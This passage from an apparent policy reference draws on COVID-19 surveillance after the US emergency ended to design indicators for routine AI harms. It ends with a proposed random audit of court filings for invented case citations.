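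The US public health emergency for COVID-19 ended on May 11, 2023, and the CDC's legal authority to collect several kinds of data expired the same day. The agency had to choose among signals for a harm that was becoming routine. *COVID-19 Surveillance After Expiration of the Public Health Emergency Declaration* (Silk, Scobie and colleagues, 2023) describes what it kept and what it gave up.

One of the measures it gave up was the best-known number, the national count of reported cases. Silk and colleagues write that the count had become less representative of actual infections as laboratory testing declined, people tested themselves at home and reporting practices changed. Laboratories reported about 17.4 million standard genetic tests a week in January 2022, but fewer than a million a week by late April 2023. Many state and local authorities had already stopped publishing case counts.

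*Correlations and Timeliness of COVID-19 Surveillance Data Sources and Indicators* (Scobie, Panaggio and colleagues, 2023) compared ten indicators to find replacements. The study shifted each indicator up to 35 days earlier or later to find where it best matched hospital admissions. It then calculated how closely each indicator followed the other nine, on average, and how its level compared with admissions before and after April 1, 2022.

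| Indicator | Timing relative to admissions | Average correlation with the others | Change in level relative to admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital admissions | | 0.57 | |
| Share of hospital beds with COVID patients | 3 days later | 0.57 | ×0.93 |
| Share of deaths, from death certificates | 8 days later | 0.56 | ×0.58 |
| Share of emergency visits | 4 days earlier | 0.54 | ×1.3 |
| Share of intensive care beds | 4 days later | 0.54 | ×0.51 |
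| Death rate, from death certificates | 8 days later | 0.53 | ×0.41 |
| Reported cases | 1 day earlier | 0.51 | ×0.86 |
| Share of tests positive, all laboratory reports | 4 days earlier | 0.48 | ×2.8 |
| Share of tests positive, volunteer laboratories | 4 days earlier | 0.43 | ×2.1 |
| Death rate, from health departments' totals | 21 days later | 0.29 | ×0.62 |

Correlation alone would have been a weak reason to drop case counts, which scored only 0.06 below admissions. Three of the ten indicators came from the same hospital reports, so they probably raised one another's averages. These were also rank correlations, which measure whether two series rise and fall together, so a slow decline in the share of infections reported barely affects them.

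The last column reveals drift better, but it needs interpreting. Scobie and colleagues link the jump in positive tests to the decline in testing. They think intensive care use and deaths fell relative to admissions because immunity, better treatment and new variants had made the disease less severe. If infections were milder, each admission probably represented more infections than before, so reported cases should have risen relative to admissions if the reporting rate had stayed constant. Instead, they fell by 14% relative to admissions, which suggests that the reporting rate dropped by more than 14%. This fits the survey by Santillana and colleagues, in which official counts fell to about a third of the infections that people reported.

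The CDC chose hospital admissions as its main indicator because they gave a clear signal, were available for every county and kept continuity with the old "community levels", which had rated each county low, medium or high. The old and new ratings agreed more than 99% of the time across 3,220 counties. Such high agreement was almost inevitable, because admissions had largely determined the old ratings and the cutoffs were the same.

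Among the other indicators, emergency visits and positive tests would give early warning, and the share of deaths due to COVID-19 would track severity. That share is useful for recent weeks because death certificates for COVID-19 and for other causes arrive with similar delays, so missing certificates reduce the numerator and denominator by about the same proportion. An agency could likewise track AI fraud as a share of all fraud complaints, provided that complaints about AI fraud and other fraud arrive with similar delays.

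With the change, the public lost the color-coded maps of transmission and community levels, and the CDC stopped publishing monthly rates by vaccination status. The CDC could now report the share of positive tests only by region, because some states had only one participating laboratory. Network for Public Health Law's *End of COVID-19 Public Health Emergency Brings Changes to CDC Data Collection* (2023) describes a return to a fragmented system in which states and localities rely on their own legal powers.

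The new main indicator then proved unstable in the CDC's sense, because for six months it relied on voluntary reporting. Hospitals no longer had to report admissions from May 1, 2024, according to CDC's *COVID-19 Hospital Data Reporting* (2024), though the agency encouraged them to continue. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, made reporting compulsory again from November 1.

### Rating the AI signals

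The table below rates the five kinds of AI signal on the nine attributes, plus a constant reporting rate. An arrow shows how a rating changes as a harm goes from new to routine, and a single rating applies at both stages. The ratings are this reference's own judgments, based on evidence that is often limited, and readers could reasonably disagree with many of them.

| Attribute | News | Incident databases | Complaints | Required reports | Telemetry |
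|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Flexibility | High | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Data quality | Medium → low | Medium | Low | High → medium | Medium |
| Acceptability | High → low | High → medium | Medium | Medium → low | Medium |
| Sensitivity | Low → very low | Low → very low | Low | Medium → low | Low → high |
| Predictive value positive | Medium → low | High | Medium | High | Low → high |
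| Representativeness | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Timeliness | High → medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low → high |
| Stability | High | Low | High | Medium | Low |
| Constant reporting rate | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |

News coverage gets its best ratings for new harms, because reporters can cover anything without waiting for a form or a definition. Its data quality and predictive value fall once general articles about a trend replace reports on individual cases. Its sensitivity also drops, but that rating is the least certain, because deepfakes still get plenty of coverage even though they have become familiar.

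Incident databases share most of these weaknesses because they depend on the news. Human editors raise a database's predictive value by rejecting vague stories, and the ratings assume the database has them. The stability of these databases is low because a handful of volunteers supply most of the material.

Complaints have low sensitivity throughout, with fewer than 3% of fraud victims telling any government body. They do better on constancy because the share of victims who complained to someone hardly changed in 12 years. The rating would be lower for minor chatbot failures, where people don't expect a refund.

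Required reports work best for severe events that clearly meet a legal threshold. Most routine harms fall below that threshold, and regulators may let companies summarize familiar problems, as they did with medical devices. Companies also become less willing to file reports when they have thousands of similar events to describe.

Telemetry is the only signal that gets markedly better as a harm becomes routine. A provider can't count a harm until someone has defined it and built a classifier to find it, so sensitivity to a new harm starts near zero. As the harm becomes common, the provider has more cases for testing the classifier, and a larger share of the conversations it flags are real cases. For a classifier with 80% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, that share is only 7% when the harm occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations, but 44% when it occurs in 1 in 1,000.

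Telemetry still has low stability because a company can change its definitions or stop publishing at any time. It gets only medium ratings for data quality and constancy because companies would be assessing their own performance, as hospitals did with ventilator-associated pneumonia. Outside audits could raise both ratings.

An agency should therefore expect to change the signal it relies on as a harm becomes routine. News, databases and complaints are the best way to discover a new harm. Once the harm is common, the agency should track its trend with measurements from random samples and use required reports to cover the most severe cases.

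### Four design rules and their costs

*One signal should track a severe outcome that is hard to overlook.* Excess deaths did this during the pandemic, because counting them doesn't require a doctor to decide that COVID-19 was the cause. ASPE, a policy office in the US health department, says these estimates measure the full extent of the pandemic's effect on mortality, and that testing data were the lowest in quality. For AI, the outcome could be robotaxi crashes that deploy an airbag, or fraud losses above a fixed sum. Excess deaths would rarely help here, because a rise in suicides, for example, wouldn't show whether chatbots had contributed.

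Severe outcomes are rare, so the signal is noisy. If a harm kills 10 people in an average year, chance alone will produce 15 or more deaths in about one year in 12. The link between severe and ordinary harm can also change, as it did when COVID-19 became milder. A falling death count is then weak evidence of how many people are affected.

A yearly audit of a random sample can show how far an easier-to-collect monthly signal has drifted. If audits find that a harm has grown by 50% while complaints have grown by 10%, the reporting rate has fallen by 27%, and analysts can correct the monthly figures. Audits mainly require reviewers' time, access to private records and, for rare harms, large samples. A sample of 2 million conversations would contain only about 20 cases of a harm that occurs in 1 of every 100,000.

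*Old and new definitions should run in parallel*, because even a small change of wording can break a signal. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes an automated search that tracked court decisions about invented citations by looking for the warning that the legal database Westlaw attaches to them. The search stopped working when Westlaw reworded the warning. Anyone who watched only the number of alerts would have thought the problem had disappeared.

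During an overlap, analysts apply the old and new definitions to the same cases and measure the difference. If 225 of 300 cases under the old, broader definition also meet the new one, the new count should be about 75% of the old, give or take 5 percentage points. With only 30 cases, the margin grows to about 15 points. Staff have to do much of the work twice, and companies will object to filing two sets of reports.

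*Agencies should write down in advance when they will retire a signal.* The end of a legal emergency determined when the CDC dropped case counts, which had already been becoming less reliable for more than a year. A better rule would depend on the signal's performance. For example, an agency might stop using a count for trends once two audits in a row show that its reporting rate has changed by more than a third and a replacement has run alongside it for a year.

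The rule for retiring a signal shouldn't depend on the signal's own count. A plan to retire a signal after 12 quiet months would end it just when people had stopped reporting. Even a good rule can force an agency to keep paying for a signal it no longer trusts, or to drop one for reasons that made sense only when it wrote the rule. A signal that fails to measure trends may still be worth keeping for other information, such as the stories in an incident database.

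### One index or several signals

Several signals will often disagree, and one response is to average them, as Trout and colleagues did in their paper on AI insurance. They set each series to 1 in 2023, then averaged four of them into an incident index: entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits over frontier AI, disclosures by OpenAI and disclosures by Anthropic.

Their usage index averages five series: the number of people using Gemini, the number using ChatGPT, messages sent to ChatGPT, the amount of text and other data that models process, and business spending on models, which counts double. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.196. They take this fall to about 20% as a sign of growing reliability.

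Trout and colleagues checked this result by leaving out each series in turn, then each pair. The ratio fell in 44 of 45 versions. The exception left out both the AI Incident Database and lawsuits, so the incident index contained only company disclosures and rose to 145.8. They attribute this mostly to missing data, since neither of Anthropic's two series has a usable figure for 2023.

Leaving series out shows whether the result depends on one or two of them, but it can't reveal a bias that most of them share. If victims and reporters lose interest in familiar failures, counts of news-reported incidents and lawsuits could both fall behind the true number of harms.

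Trout and colleagues call the incident index "a very noisy signal" and acknowledge other biases, which point in different directions. Company disclosures rise when detection improves, and they include harms the company prevented. The number of lawsuits depends on which cases lawyers think they can win. On the usage side, Google runs AI on every search, which inflates the amount of data that models process.

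A single data series can greatly affect an index. In 2024 OpenAI removed shared links to users' chats in bulk because it was ending that feature. These removals made up more than 80% of the moderation actions the company took on its own initiative that year. Trout and colleagues excluded them, but an automated index would have recorded the product change as an enormous rise in harm.

The index does support a modest conclusion, which is that recorded incidents grew much more slowly than use. For harm per use to have stayed constant, the share of harm recorded would have had to fall by about 80%. That is a larger drop than the 61% for swine flu, though not so much larger that it can be ruled out. The index is less suitable for following harm from year to year, because averaging can hide the disagreement that analysts most need to see:

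| Signal | Year 1 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| News stories | 100 | 40 |
| Complaints | 100 | 60 |
| Harm found by a random audit | 100 | 200 |
| Average | 100 | 100 |

In this invented case, the index stays flat while harm doubles. Anyone who saw the three signals separately would at least ask why the audit differed from the other two. An index also depends on every one of its component signals continuing. The CDC's old community levels combined hospital data with case counts, so the CDC had to end them when the case counts ended.

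Separate signals can confuse the public, as ASPE warned when different parts of the US health department published different COVID-19 estimates. The CDC later used one main indicator and a few others, each with a stated purpose, which is a reasonable compromise. For a routine AI harm, the main indicator should usually be the audited rate, and officials could judge it against both an absolute limit and last year's rate.

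### A design for invented citations in court

Invented citations in court filings are well suited to an audit because courts keep the filings, and anyone with a good legal database can check whether a cited case exists.

The best-known count is Damien Charlotin's tracker of court decisions. It grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). Robert reports that it had reached 2,334 by November 23, 2026. But the number of cases per quarter fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by then, a pace of about 200 for the full quarter, though some recent decisions had probably not reached the tracker yet.

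Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. He may be right, but lawyers are also using AI more. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used it at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. Judges may have become less inclined to write about fake citations. Charlotin also finds some cases through referrals, which people may send less often as the subject loses its novelty. He had four or five interviews a week in the tracker's first six months and has fewer now.

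The rise in 2025 was also ambiguous. eDiscovery Today doubted that better detection explained it and asked why, if it did, nobody had found more cases from 2023 and 2024. That objection is fair if detection means searching for decisions, but it doesn't rule out that judges had become more willing to write them.

The tracker doesn't claim to settle this. Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, explains that it covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on invented material, with some exceptions, and doesn't track the wider universe of fake citations in filings. Other sources give different totals even for decisions. UNC Law Library compared three of them for the United States in early June 2026:

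| Source | Federal decisions | State decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin's tracker | About 720 | About 340 | 1,058 |
| Lexis | 673 | 216 | 889 |
| Westlaw | 645 | 152 | 797 |

The three sources have similar figures for federal courts, with the highest 12% above the lowest. For state courts, the tracker has more than twice as many decisions as Westlaw. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, but a count of state decisions clearly depends heavily on who searches for them.

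#### The audit

An auditor would draw 2,000 briefs and motions at random from a list of all those filed in a set of courts during a year. Software would extract the citations and look each one up. Hicks describes how the nonprofit Free Law Project builds free tools for checking citations against real court records. Lawyers would then review every citation the software couldn't find, without knowing who had filed the document.

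The case definition could be a filing that cites at least one decision that doesn't exist. A misspelled name or wrong page number wouldn't count. The auditor wouldn't need to prove that AI was involved, which is often impossible. Instead, the auditor could run the same check on filings from 2021, before ChatGPT, to measure how often people cited nonexistent decisions without it.

Suppose the audit finds 12 affected filings, or 0.6% of those checked (95% confidence interval about 0.3% to 1.0%). If these courts receive 500,000 such filings a year, about 3,000 contain an invented case, though the true number is probably between 1,500 and 5,000. If the tracker lists 150 decisions from the same courts and year, and each concerns one filing, its reporting rate is about 5% (range 3% to 10%). Repeating the audit would show whether that rate was changing.

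A sample of 2,000 filings is too small to track the trend well. If the true rate doubled and the auditor drew another 2,000 filings, they would have only about a one-in-two chance of detecting the change. The table shows how many filings each of two audits would need for an 80% chance at the usual 5% significance level.

| Change from 0.6% | Filings in each audit |
|---|---|
| Doubles to 1.2% | About 3,900 |
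| Halves to 0.3% | About 7,800 |
| Falls by 19% to 0.49% | About 68,000 |

The 19% fall matches the tracker's drop between the first and third quarters of 2026, so confirming a change that small would take a very large audit. An audit that size may be practical because software does the first check and lawyers read only what it flags, but fees for obtaining court documents could be a problem.

The auditor also doesn't have to wait years for a trend. Old filings are still available, so one team could sample filings from every year since 2021 and check them with the same software and rules. That would show whether the rise in 2025 and the decline in 2026 were in the filings themselves or only in the decisions about them.

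The audit's result doesn't depend on judges or reporters staying interested, because they don't select or recognize the cases. The audit can count a fake citation that no opposing lawyer noticed, no judge wrote about, and nobody sent to a tracker.

The audit could also show who files invented citations. In the British tracker that Lee maintains, 64% of entries involve people without a lawyer and 18% involve lawyers or their firms. Lee cautions that these figures don't show which group makes errors at a higher rate. People without lawyers may cite more fake cases, or judges may catch them more often. An auditor could sample each group separately and compare their error rates.

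#### What the audit could miss

A reference database can contain fake cases. In 2023 a judge attached a case ChatGPT had made up to his opinion as an example. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis both added its full text at first, then removed it within days. An auditor should check against more than one source and save a fixed copy of each, so that later corrections don't change earlier results.

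AI can also invent a quotation from a real case or misstate what the case decided. If better models stop inventing cases but still make these subtler mistakes, the audited rate will fall even though some of the harm continues. To catch these mistakes, lawyers could read a smaller random sample, perhaps 300 filings, in full. This would be expensive, and two lawyers should read each filing independently because judging whether a decision has been described accurately takes interpretation.

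The auditor won't be able to see some filings, including sealed ones and those from courts that don't put their records online. The auditor should report results only for the courts on the original list. If more courts publish their records later, the auditor should keep basing the trend on the original courts and report a separate figure for the larger group.

#### The rest of the set

To measure a severe outcome, the auditor could count court decisions that rely on an invented case. UNC Law Library notes that at least one judge has cited fake cases. Published decisions are few enough for software to check them all without sampling. Lawyers would then have to remove decisions that mention a fake case only to condemn it.

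If successive audits show that the reporting rate of Charlotin's tracker has changed by more than a third, its count should no longer be used to measure the trend. The tracker would still be useful for showing how courts respond and for spotting new kinds of error. Applying this rule would require audits of more than 2,000 filings, because at that sample size chance could easily produce an apparent change that large.
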